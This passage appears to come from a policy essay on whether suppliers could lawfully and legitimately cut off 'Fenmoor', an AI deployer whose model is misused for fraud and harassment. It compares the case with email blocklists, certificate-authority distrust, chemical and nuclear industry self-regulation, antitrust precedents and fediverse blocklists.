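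The list's influence depended on how many providers used it. Spam Resource's *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL* (2001) pointed out that when MAPS restricted access to save money, it lost users and therefore some of its power to make listed companies reform.

The best-known blocklist operator today is Spamhaus, founded in 1998. It keeps separate lists for known spam operations, hijacked computers, and addresses, such as home connections, that should not deliver mail directly. This lets it use different removal rules for each list. An entry for an infected computer can expire by itself, but only the provider responsible for the address can request the removal of a known spam operation. Post had said he would worry more if a single list dominated. Spamhaus still has competitors, but so many mail servers consult it that a wrongly listed sender can't easily ignore the listing.

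Researchers have found surprisingly little agreement among internet blocklists. Feal, Vallina and colleagues (2021), in *Blocklist Babel*, collected 2,093 free lists of various kinds over six months. The lists generally had few entries in common, and many publishers did not explain how they had compiled them. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared 1.79 million domain names from network traffic with three free lists, which matched 2,907, 236 and 27 of them. Only 30 names were on two lists and none was on all three, so the share that more than one list had caught was

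30 / (2,907 + 236 + 27 − 30) = 30 / 3,140 ≈ 1%

A consensus threshold of two would have discarded the other 99%.

Low overlap between lists means that a party's reputation depends on which lists are used. It doesn't measure error, because lists that cover different kinds of abuse can differ without being wrong. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, ranks domain endings by reported abuse. *How Choice of Reputation Blocklists Affects DNS Abuse Metrics* (Hernandez Ganan, 2025) reports that one ending ranks eighth when ICANN combines all its sources but 51st when it uses only open lists. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, by Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, examines mistakes that arise because several people may share an internet address or use it one after another. A list of AI deployers that relied on internet addresses would have this problem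 with rented cloud machines.

Email blocklists have lasted nearly thirty years despite these faults. Every administrator who uses one gets less spam immediately, whatever other administrators do, and senders need administrators' servers to keep accepting their mail. Governments have played a small part, and *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2003 law as the only major US federal attempt to regulate spam. Blocklists mostly protect people from receiving spam and have not stopped spammers from sending it.

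### How browsers drop a certificate authority

Post also told the class that a blocklist built into Microsoft's browser would bother him because of the company's market position. Browser makers now have that kind of power over certificate authorities, the companies that issue the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts and shows visitors a full-page warning if a website's certificate comes from any other authority. An authority that is removed from the list therefore soon loses its customers.

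Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities when browser makers decided to stop trusting its certificates. In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017) reproduces Google's account of what followed. The number of certificates in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000 as Google's staff asked more questions. Symantec had also let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Two years earlier its certificates had made up more than 30% of all valid ones, so rejecting all Symantec certificates at once would have broken a large part of the web.

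Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, therefore spread the penalty over most of a year. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the stages. Chrome first stopped accepting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, which were the riskiest because Symantec was not yet required to record all its certificates in public logs. In October 2018 it began rejecting the rest, starting with a small percentage of users. Meanwhile, websites could buy replacements from any other trusted authority.

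The browser makers still had a coordination problem. Google warned that when only one browser distrusts a certificate authority, people often blame the browser for the error messages. Mozilla had wanted to reject the oldest certificates in December 2017, more than four months before the date Google chose. Gervase Markham of Mozilla asked its community whether to go first, explaining that Mozilla would then be the first to risk broken websites. Unless the community decided otherwise, Mozilla would accept Google's date. Two firms could settle this in a few days on a public mailing list, but hundreds of hosts would find it much harder.

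The second case began when Mozilla asked Entrust to account for a series of recent violations and for the promises it had made after similar ones in 2020, according to Wilson (2024) in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*. Wilson set a deadline of 7 June 2024 for a public report. Entrust submitted a report and then an improved version, but Mozilla found the new promises much like those Entrust had already broken.

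Google reached the same conclusion first. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) lists nine kinds of failure, including some violations that Google considered wilful, and cites public incident reports for each kind. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject only certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and that businesses could keep trusting Entrust on their own machines. Mozilla set its cut-off at 30 November, and DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, reports that Apple chose 15 November. The dates differed, but a certificate authority that three major browser makers reject can sell little to public websites.

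Public rules and evidence made these decisions easier to defend. Certificate authorities and browser makers write the basic requirements together, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) states that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to them. Authorities must also report their own incidents publicly. Outsiders could therefore check most of the case against Entrust, but they have to take much of Anthropic's evidence about copied models on trust. Google still has sole discretion over penalties, and no independent body hears appeals.

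Neither Symantec nor Entrust regained its position. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building new systems. In a discussion started by Rowley (2025), *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, an employee of Sectigo, another competitor, explained that Sectigo had taken over Entrust's customers and contracts and that Entrust was now reselling other companies' certificates. The sanctions protected users by moving the work to other firms. They may also have made the remaining certificate authorities more careful, though Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the removal of two more, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

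Entrust's gentle cut-off did not work everywhere. Ayer warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that many other programs copy Mozilla's list of authorities. Some of these programs could not apply a cut-off date, so they had to trust an authority completely or not at all. People who copied the list lost the details that made it fair, as also happened on the fediverse.

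### A chemical industry code without expulsions

Chemical companies had a strong reason to restrain one another. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 by requiring every member to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

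The codes listed what companies had to set up but gave no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each decided by how much, and a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody else had to check it. The association helped slow members rather than expelling them, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had expelled none for this.

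King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used the toxic releases that American factories had to report to the government each year from 1987 to 1996, and compared each factory's pollution with what would be expected for its size and industry. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so the comparison can't prove that membership slowed improvement. But it is good evidence that the programme's meetings, shared advice and mild embarrassment did not produce the extra improvement its supporters expected.

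King and Lenox suggest two reasons. A company with a poor record may join to hide it, and a company that has joined may complete the paperwork without doing the work it describes. Either way, membership becomes a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless firms look alike. A joint promise by AI deployers could have the same effect if signing it earned them trust and nobody checked whether they kept it.

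The association later made the programme stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that a management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme required outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King reports newer research in which participants were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. This is consistent with the view that verification helps, but other things also changed over those years.

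Responsible Care may have helped the chemical industry's reputation more than it helped people living near its plants. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. Investors may have believed that the other companies had become safer, or only that the public and the government would now be easier on them. Companies that already benefit from a programme without penalties have little reason to add them.

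### Peach Bottom

The American nuclear industry also feared that one company's accident would ruin the whole industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it created a much more intrusive system. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plants' owners fund, sends experienced staff, including people from other plants, to inspect each plant. It normally reports its findings privately to the owner. INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, can.

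INPO had serious complaints about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania more than a year before it shut. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, describes a December 1985 inspection that found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. Some operators had been reading unauthorised material at work. In January INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate predicted that nothing would improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

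The government's first penalty didn't solve the problem either. NRC records show that the agency fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors and sent a letter to the same chairman. In March 1987 the agency received reports about the control room. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, says that operators had at times left it unattended and that witnesses had seen some of them asleep. After confirming this, the NRC ordered the company on 31 March to stop running its reactors.

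INPO had more influence once the plant was earning nothing. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert, and the company's president resigned in February 1988. In a letter that January, Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) told the NRC that its restart plan addressed INPO's past and current findings and Pate's recommendations. The company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* named leadership and the station's culture as its main themes, much as Pate had. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

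The company's peers therefore identified the problem early, but most of the pressure to fix it came from the regulator. We can't know how much the company would have done for INPO alone after March 1987, but it had 15 months to respond before the shutdown, and its operators were still falling asleep. The threat of regulatory action can also strengthen peer inspection at other plants, because it gives owners a good reason to take private warnings seriously. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had twice given its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

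### Where AI deployers fit

The table compares the four cases with AI deployment.

| Case | Can peers see the offence? | Who enforces | What exclusion costs | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes, because spam reaches their own servers | Thousands of mail servers that rely on a few lists | Almost nothing for the receiver; lost mail for the sender and sometimes its neighbours | Small |
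| Web certificates | Mostly, through public logs and incident reports | A few browser makers | Complaints about error messages for the browser; most of the business for the authority | Small |
| Chemicals, to 2000 | Poorly, because members assess themselves | One association, which expelled nobody | A member's fees for the association; the programme's good name for the company | Pollution law, but no backing for the code |
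| Nuclear power | Yes, through inspections | One industry body | Little for the inspectors; a closed plant for the owner if the regulator agrees | A regulator that can stop the reactors |
| AI deployers | Partly | Many suppliers, a few of them very large | A customer for the supplier; anything from a nuisance to the whole business for the deployer | Depends on the conduct |

Peers can observe a deployer's public products almost as easily as they can observe spam. Anyone can ask Fenmoor's model for a fraudulent message and save the answer. Peers can't see how the company handles abuse reports or what its customers do in private, and unlike a certificate authority, it isn't required to publish its incidents. On these matters outsiders have to rely on the company's own account, as they do with a chemical company that grades itself.

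The number of enforcers depends on what the deployer needs. A business that relies on one of a few leading models or payment companies is in a position like Entrust's, and those suppliers could probably agree on dates and stages, as the browser makers did. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on rented machines is more like a bulk mailer, because it can try one small host after another. A shared list would help those hosts recognise the deployer, but it would be useful only if they wanted to refuse it.

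AI suppliers compare worst in their willingness to impose sanctions because, unlike mail administrators and browser makers, they would lose income to protect strangers. They may share a reputation with the rest of the AI industry, but chemical companies also shared a reputation, and they adopted a code without enforcing it.

Government involvement also varies with the offence. If the law already prohibits what a deployer is doing, as European Union law does for AI tools that digitally undress people, a hub or host that warns the deployer can also threaten to report it. The warning then works somewhat like one from INPO. No regulator has a rule against what Fenmoor does, so its suppliers could threaten only to stop serving it.

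## Can companies lawfully agree to shun an AI firm?

Fenmoor's suppliers can each threaten to stop serving it, but competition law limits their ability to make that threat together. A supplier that drops Fenmoor for breaking the supplier's own terms runs little legal risk. The risk grows when several suppliers consult the same list of offenders and then decide separately, and it is greatest when competing suppliers agree to refuse service.

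In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. This ban doesn't cover a company acting alone, and in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) the Supreme Court confirmed that a business can generally choose its customers. It must still honour its contracts, and it can't refuse service as a way of building a monopoly.

Companies that react the same way to the same list have not necessarily agreed on anything either. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement. But judges can infer one from the circumstances. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded restrictions on rival cinemas. Each distributor knew that the plan required the others to take part, and the Court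 found a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another. A list maintainer who writes to ten hosts asking them all to drop Fenmoor by Friday would risk a similar finding.

When suppliers decide separately, a deployer rejected by one can go to another that sees nothing wrong. An agreement among suppliers removes that option, which makes the sanction more effective but also makes it a restraint on competition. Suppliers that are afraid to go first could each promise to act once four others have agreed. This would solve their coordination problem, but between competitors the promise is also written evidence of an agreement. A company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage, and the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one participant in the agreement.

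### Dress designers, stationers and safety

In the 1930s American dress designers ran something close to a shared blocklist. Copying a dress design was generally legal, but members of the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, put offenders on a "red card" list, fined members who sold to them, and ran its own trial and appeal tribunals. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court ruled the scheme unlawful and called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency". The Court held that the boycott would have been illegal even if every state had prohibited copying.

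*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave groups more freedom to exclude a firm. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically illegal. It reserved automatic illegality mainly for boycotts in which powerful firms cut a competitor off from something it needs to compete, with no plausible gain in efficiency. Courts judge other exclusions under the "rule of reason", weighing their actual effects on competition. The Court also held that the lack of a hearing did not decide the antitrust question. A group can therefore exclude a firm lawfully without a fair procedure, and following one does not make an illegal boycott lawful.

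A safety motive offers companies only limited legal protection. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies would not supply gas for its burner because a trade association had denied the burner its seal of approval. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

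Safety can still count in a boycott's favor if it makes a market work better. Gallagher, in *X's likelihood of prevailing in boycott suit is higher than I thought*, describes a 2004 case in which several businesses kept a limousine company out of trade publications because it would not accept certain safety standards. The appeals court declined to treat this as automatically illegal, since safer limousines could raise public confidence and therefore demand. Fenmoor's suppliers would find that argument harder to make, because their boycott would mainly benefit victims of fraud and harassment, who aren't customers in any of the markets concerned.

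### The advertisers' boycott of X

Elon Musk's social network X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several companies in 2024 over the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which wrote standards for where brands should advertise. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, X alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising on the site in late 2022 and that dozens of others cut back substantially. The federation said its standards were voluntary.

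Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. She reasoned that even if the advertisers had organised a boycott, they had only decided not to buy ads themselves. X had not alleged that they meant to hand the market to one of its rivals, or that they had tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. By this reasoning, suppliers that jointly refuse to deal with Fenmoor would be safer if they didn't pressure other suppliers to do the same. Some fediverse administrators block any server that won't block an offender, and companies that copied this tactic would lose one of the arguments that helped the advertisers.

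Boyle's ruling may be overturned. X has appealed against ten of the advertisers, and the appeal was still pending in early November 2026. The Justice Department has sided with X, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that a boycott can directly injure a trading partner, whether or not any of the partner's competitors is involved. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither party, thinks Boyle merged the question of whether X's loss is of a kind that antitrust law compensates with the question of whether the boycott harmed competition at all. It thinks X has adequately alleged such a loss, but takes no position on harm to competition. The advertisers respond that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's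 *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

The dismissal came too late for GARM, which had shut down two days after X sued because, according to Webster (2024), it couldn't afford to fight. In July 2026 the federation settled with X and promised not to revive GARM or start anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). A volunteer group that publishes a list of AI deployers would have even less money for lawyers, so a deployer could close it down by suing, even with a weak case.

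### The FTC's orders against advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, has acted against the agencies that buy advertising for brands. In September 2025 it first let Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion on condition that Omnicom stop steering money away from publishers because of their political views, unless an individual client asks it to (FTC, 2025). The FTC obtained similar orders against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu in April 2026 and against Havas in June, so the six largest agencies are now all under orders.

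The FTC argues that the agencies used to compete by offering clients different ways to avoid unsuitable websites, and that a common "Brand Safety Floor" ended this competition. Cloud companies compete partly through their terms of use, so by the same logic, a common minimum standard for AI deployers could look like an agreement to stop competing on those terms. The law firm Proskauer expects scrutiny of any industry, including technology, whose members agree on an ethical standard that shuts out certain businesses. It also recounts the FTC's allegation that the floor began with uncontroversial categories such as piracy and spam and grew to include "misinformation" in 2022.

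*Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) still lets WPP make everyday business decisions by itself. WPP can also apply a list of publishers that a client has drawn up, even one based on politics, but it can't offer that list to another client. The order bars WPP from agreeing with rival agencies to restrict business with a publisher over its news or political commentary.

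The order is a limited guide to AI sanctions. It concerns viewpoints and journalistic standards, and it excludes fraudulent content. WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and because all six agencies settled, no court has ruled on the FTC's theory. The Cato Institute adds that courts have not yet decided when the First Amendment bars government agencies from challenging boycotts that are partly ideological.

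### What a list can call its targets

The compiler of a blocklist also risks a defamation suit. In the United States, a company that sues must generally show that the compiler published a false statement of fact about it, was at least careless about the truth, and damaged its reputation. Calling a company "unsafe" may pass as an opinion, but "Fenmoor ignored 40 abuse reports" is a factual claim, which the compiler can defend by producing the reports.

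Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, gives online services some protection from liability for blocking content. Section 230(c)(2)(A) covers a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Section 230(c)(2)(B) covers anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, which is roughly what a machine-readable blocklist does. Section 230(c)(1) usually protects a host that passes on someone else's blocklist entry, but the list's compiler remains responsible for its own words.

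Three cases show how far a compiler can rely on this:

- In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), an appeals court protected a security company whose software blocked Zango's programs as unwanted advertising software. One judge warned that such broad protection could shelter companies that block for anticompetitive reasons.
- In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court found that limit. Malwarebytes had labelled a direct competitor's programs "potentially unwanted", and the court held that the protection doesn't cover blocking with an anticompetitive motive. In 2023 it added that calling a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim that the competitor may challenge as false advertising.
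- In *e360 v. Spamhaus*, a bulk mailer sued over its place on an email blocklist. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, stopped defending itself, and in 2006 a judge ordered it to pay $11.7 million. After two appeals, the award had fallen to $3 by 2011.

The $3 award shows how hard it can be to prove financial losses from a listing. The case did not establish that the listing was lawful, because Spamhaus had defaulted. *Enigma* matters more for AI, because a model developer that lists a rival deployer could lose its protection under Section 230(c)(2) if the rival shows that the developer did so to win the rival's customers. A university that publishes the same entry would be much harder to accuse of that motive. Section 230(c)(2) also covers restricting access to material, so it fits a hub that delists a model better than a payment processor that closes an account.

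### Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The closest precedent concerns three Slovak banks that agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency dealer that competed with them. One bank argued that Akcenta had been operating without the required licence. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that this made no difference, because enforcing the law is a job for public authorities, not private companies. Fenmoor's suppliers would be in a weaker position than the banks, since Fenmoor hasn't broken any law that its regulator can point to.

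Companies can defend an agreement under Article 101 by proving that it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Sharing information about a firm is safer than agreeing to shun it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, for example, a shared database of suppliers with unsustainable practices generally raises no concern if members remain free to deal with every supplier in it. That example is about matters such as labour rights, so applying it to AI safety is an extrapolation.

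The Digital Services Act regulates how each service treats the customers it restricts. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes content, makes it less visible or closes an account for breach of its terms must tell the customer why, including the facts it relied on. A host that copied an entry without looking at the evidence would struggle to write this explanation. Online platforms, which publish users' material to the public, must also let users complain for free for at least six months and can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. Small companies are exempt from the complaints duty but must still give reasons.

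If Fenmoor were in the EU, both model hubs and both cloud companies would have to give it an explanation, and the hubs would also have to hear its complaint unless they were small. The Act imposes neither duty on the payment processor, whose refusal might hurt Fenmoor most.

### Should AI safety cooperation be exempt?

AI companies already exchange some warnings about misuse, but many of their lawyers are nervous about going further. An article in Just Security argues that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security. An article in Lawfare adds that the possibility of enforcement alone can deter a cautious company. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) surveys possible reforms. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the FTC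 and the Justice Department to include safe harbours for AI safety work in their new guidelines on collaboration.

Some members of Congress want to change antitrust law. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would let companies share information about AI security risks and coordinate delays to reduce those risks. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill with narrower protection, which the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) calls a "targeted affirmative defense". Companies could still be sued, but they could defeat the lawsuit by proving that they acted in good faith and only for security. According to a summary by PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, companies could also agree to delay or limit releases if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. Gold (2026), in *Senators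 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records no action on the Schiff–Banks bill since its introduction.

Opponents fear that an antitrust exemption would shelter a cartel. A cartel raises prices by agreeing to supply less, and leading developers that jointly postpone their models also agree to supply less, whatever their motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar view within the government. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request safety regulation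 and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

The objection is strong against agreed delays but much weaker against exchanging warnings, which doesn't keep any product off the market. Advance notice and the burden of proof would make a sham harder to defend, but competitors would still decide among themselves when a danger justifies a delay. An exemption may also be less necessary than its supporters think. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give AI companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it.

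None of this would help Fenmoor's suppliers much. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) describes protection for sharing threat information and coordinating defensive measures against defined national security risks. Two cloud companies that drop a six-person firm over unanswered harassment reports would probably not fit that description.

### Three ways to drop Fenmoor

The ratings in this table are rough, because they apply rulings about dresses, advertising and banking to AI.

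| What the suppliers do | US antitrust risk | EU competition risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment processor closes Fenmoor's account under its own fraud rules | Low | Low | Acting at the request of Fenmoor's competitors |
| Five suppliers read the same public file of unanswered reports and decide separately | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Promising to follow every entry, or telling one another what they will do |
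| The two cloud companies agree that neither will rent Fenmoor machines | Moderate to high | High | A large joint market share, or pressure on other hosts to join |

The legal test also depends on whether the companies making the agreement compete with each other. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a boycott is automatically illegal only if it involves an agreement between direct competitors. The two cloud companies compete with each other, and so do the two hubs. A hub and a payment processor don't, so a judge would weigh the effects of a pact between them to decide whether it was legal.

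The cloud companies' agreement would look worst if either of them also sold access to models. Fenmoor would then be a competitor as well as a customer, as Akcenta was to the Slovak banks, and it could argue that its abuse reports were a pretext. If the two companies rented out only a small share of the machines available, an American judge would probably find little harm to competition, but Fenmoor could also move to another host within days. If they controlled more of the market, the sanction would work better but be harder to defend in court.

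## What would make a peer sanction legitimate?

Fenmoor's payment processor could close the company's account with little legal risk, but that doesn't settle whether it should. A sanction is legal if no law forbids it. It is accepted if the people it affects, including the target and the target's customers and victims, think the parties imposing it have the right to. It is morally justified if there are good reasons for it, whether or not anyone accepts them.

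A sanction can be legal, widely accepted or morally justified without being all three. American law let a stationers' cooperative expel a member without a hearing, which few people would call fair. Gehl compares fediverse blocklists with older moral lists such as the Hollywood blacklist, under which film studios refused to hire suspected communists. Much of the industry went along with the blacklist, but that did not make it right. Gab's members probably never accepted that other servers were right to block them, although their administrators had good reasons.

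### Three grounds for refusing

The simplest ground for a peer sanction is freedom of association, which means nobody owes anyone else a connection. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that we may avoid people whose conduct we dislike and warn others about them, though we shouldn't parade the avoidance. Hachyderm, a fediverse server, takes a similar position in *Federation*. Its moderators consider only whether a connection brings their members more harmful content than the server can handle, and they don't expect other servers to share their rules.

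Freedom of association can justify refusing to deal even with a deployer that never agreed to any norm, because the refuser isn't claiming authority over it. But it justifies much less than a collective sanction usually involves. It covers a host's own refusal and perhaps a warning to others, but not pressure on other hosts to refuse too. A host that drops a deployer also ends the deployer's associations with its customers, who may have wanted to stay. The argument also weakens as the refuser grows, because a small publisher dropped by a dominant model hub may have almost nowhere else to go.

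A second ground is consent to a shared code. *The digital covenant* (Gehl and Zulli, 2023) argues that Mastodon's servers are held together by a covenant, unlike corporate social media, which uses contracts. In a covenant, an idea from federalist political theory, groups govern themselves but unite around shared ethical values. Gehl, interviewed in George Mason University's *A Decentralized Internet is Possible*, suggests that the philosopher Iris Marion Young might call these a "thin set of global values". Gehl and Zulli use the theory to explain how people on Mastodon justify denying or revoking membership. On this reasoning, a server that abandons the shared values gives up its claim to stay connected.

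Mastodon's developers wrote one such code, the Mastodon Server Covenant. Under it, Mastodon (2019) promised to link from its website only to servers that actively moderate against racism, sexism, homophobia and transphobia, make daily backups, give more than one person emergency access, and warn users three months before closing. But the code binds only servers that sign it, and Rozenshtein points out in *Moderating the Fediverse* that the others remain full members of the network. If a server breaks its promise, its consent justifies little more than removing the link to it.

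Consent therefore can't justify a sanction against a deployer that never agreed. Joining a network also doesn't count as tacitly accepting its customs if those customs are unsettled. According to The Nexus of Privacy, the fediverse has no general agreement on when to block a server, so a newcomer has nothing definite to accept. Fenmoor did accept the terms of its ten suppliers, so each supplier can enforce its own terms, but Fenmoor never agreed to let them enforce one another's.

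The third ground, preventing harm to outsiders, doesn't need the deployer's agreement, since the people who received fraudulent messages written with Fenmoor's model never agreed to receive them. This is also the only ground of the three that gives a supplier a good reason to ask other companies to join the sanction.

A host that refuses a deployer because it wants no part in the business achieves its aim once the connection ends. A host that refuses in order to prevent harm has a harder standard to meet. It needs evidence of the harm, a reason to think refusing will reduce it, and some assurance that refusing won't do more damage than it prevents. If Fenmoor is back online in two days with the same customers, the novelists have lost two days of work and the victims have gained almost nothing. The fediverse evidence is likewise stronger for blocks that protect a server's own users than for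 blocks meant to reform the target.

### Answering for other people's conduct

Most of Fenmoor's customers have harmed nobody, so peers who sanction it for harm also have to explain why a deployer should answer for what some of its users do. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Cities* (2025) considers this question for the fediverse, drawing on a June 2024 workshop with eighteen experts. It notes that defederation makes a server responsible for its members' overall conduct, which gives members a reason to care how others in their community behave.

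Carnegie imagines two cities joined by a bridge that either government can blow up. Destroying it might seem an easy decision if everyone in one city regularly attacks the other. The decision is much harder if half the residents are peaceful and their government wants good relations but can't control the rest. In a similar example, a server with 20 million users finds harmful content coming from a server with 5,000. The smaller server's moderators don't endorse the content and may lack the capacity to deal with it. Carnegie suggests that the larger server could spend more on moderating the content itself if it wants to support a network of many independent servers. If it blocked the smaller server instead, the smaller server's users would lose far more than its own.

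The example gives powerful parties a special duty of restraint. It also suggests asking why a deployer has failed to act. If Fenmoor's six employees couldn't cope with the abuse reports, a large cloud company might reasonably offer them time or a filtering tool first. Being overwhelmed is a weaker excuse after three months without a single reply. Carnegie produced the paper with support from Meta, the owner of Threads. The paper's advice places more demands on Meta than on small servers, but it also recommends that large services publish block decisions for others to adopt, which would increase Meta's influence.

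Rozenshtein defends the fediverse's system on the principle of "content-moderation subsidiarity", his term for leaving decisions to individual servers instead of a central authority. He argues that a large platform can't serve a diverse public under one central set of rules without angering many of its users. The fediverse does without the central rules. His main example is Gab, where separate decisions by other servers left more than 99% of users interacting only with one another.

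This argument depends on the decisions really being separate, which they aren't when servers or hosts automatically copy one list.

Even a careful local decision can separate people who need each other. The Nexus of Privacy quotes a Black user who said their server wouldn't have lasted a month without blocklists. The user wanted a better way for reformed servers to get off the lists, but wouldn't accept racist abuse for the sake of openness. The same article quotes an account of a celebrity's Twitter blocklist that included many trans artists, some only because of a Star Trek joke. The artists depended on selling music and art online, and according to the account, some lost all their income.

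Erika Melder, Ada Lerner and Michael Ann DeVito study the tension between community protection and mutual aid in *A Blocklist is a Boundary* (2025). A block can keep harassers away from a vulnerable group but also cut its members off from people who buy their work or help with their rent. An AI sanction could create a similar conflict if people who needed protection from Fenmoor's abusive customers also relied on the company's model for their work.

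### The case against peer sanctions

Critics of email blocklists called their supporters vigilantes, and the charge applies whenever the same people accuse, investigate and punish. Van Raemdonck points out in *The value of blocklists* that what one person experiences as harassment, another may see as correcting a breach of social norms. People may also impose sanctions for personal reasons. A 2012 guide to email blocklists, quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, warns of "spite listings" of people who had insulted the list's operator. Carnegie reports that people have misused #FediBlock for personal disputes, and that harassers have used it to discredit their critics.

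A second objection is that peer sanctions may let the largest firms rule. The Nexus of Privacy quotes Christine Lemmer-Webber, a critic of blocklists, who predicts that moderation based on them always ends in centralisation. If a sanction on an AI deployer works only when the biggest hub and cloud companies take part, those companies decide which norms are enforced. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would give Hugging Face's say in those decisions to a firm that supplies much of the industry.

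The harm to innocent users is easier to see with a number. Suppose that 40 of Fenmoor's 4,000 customers use its model for fraud or harassment. Taking the whole service offline would then cut off 99 other customers for each offender:

(4,000 − 40) / 40 = 99

The suppliers know they will punish the 99, though they could say they don't mean to. To justify it, they would have to show that the 40 are doing serious harm and that nothing narrower would stop them.

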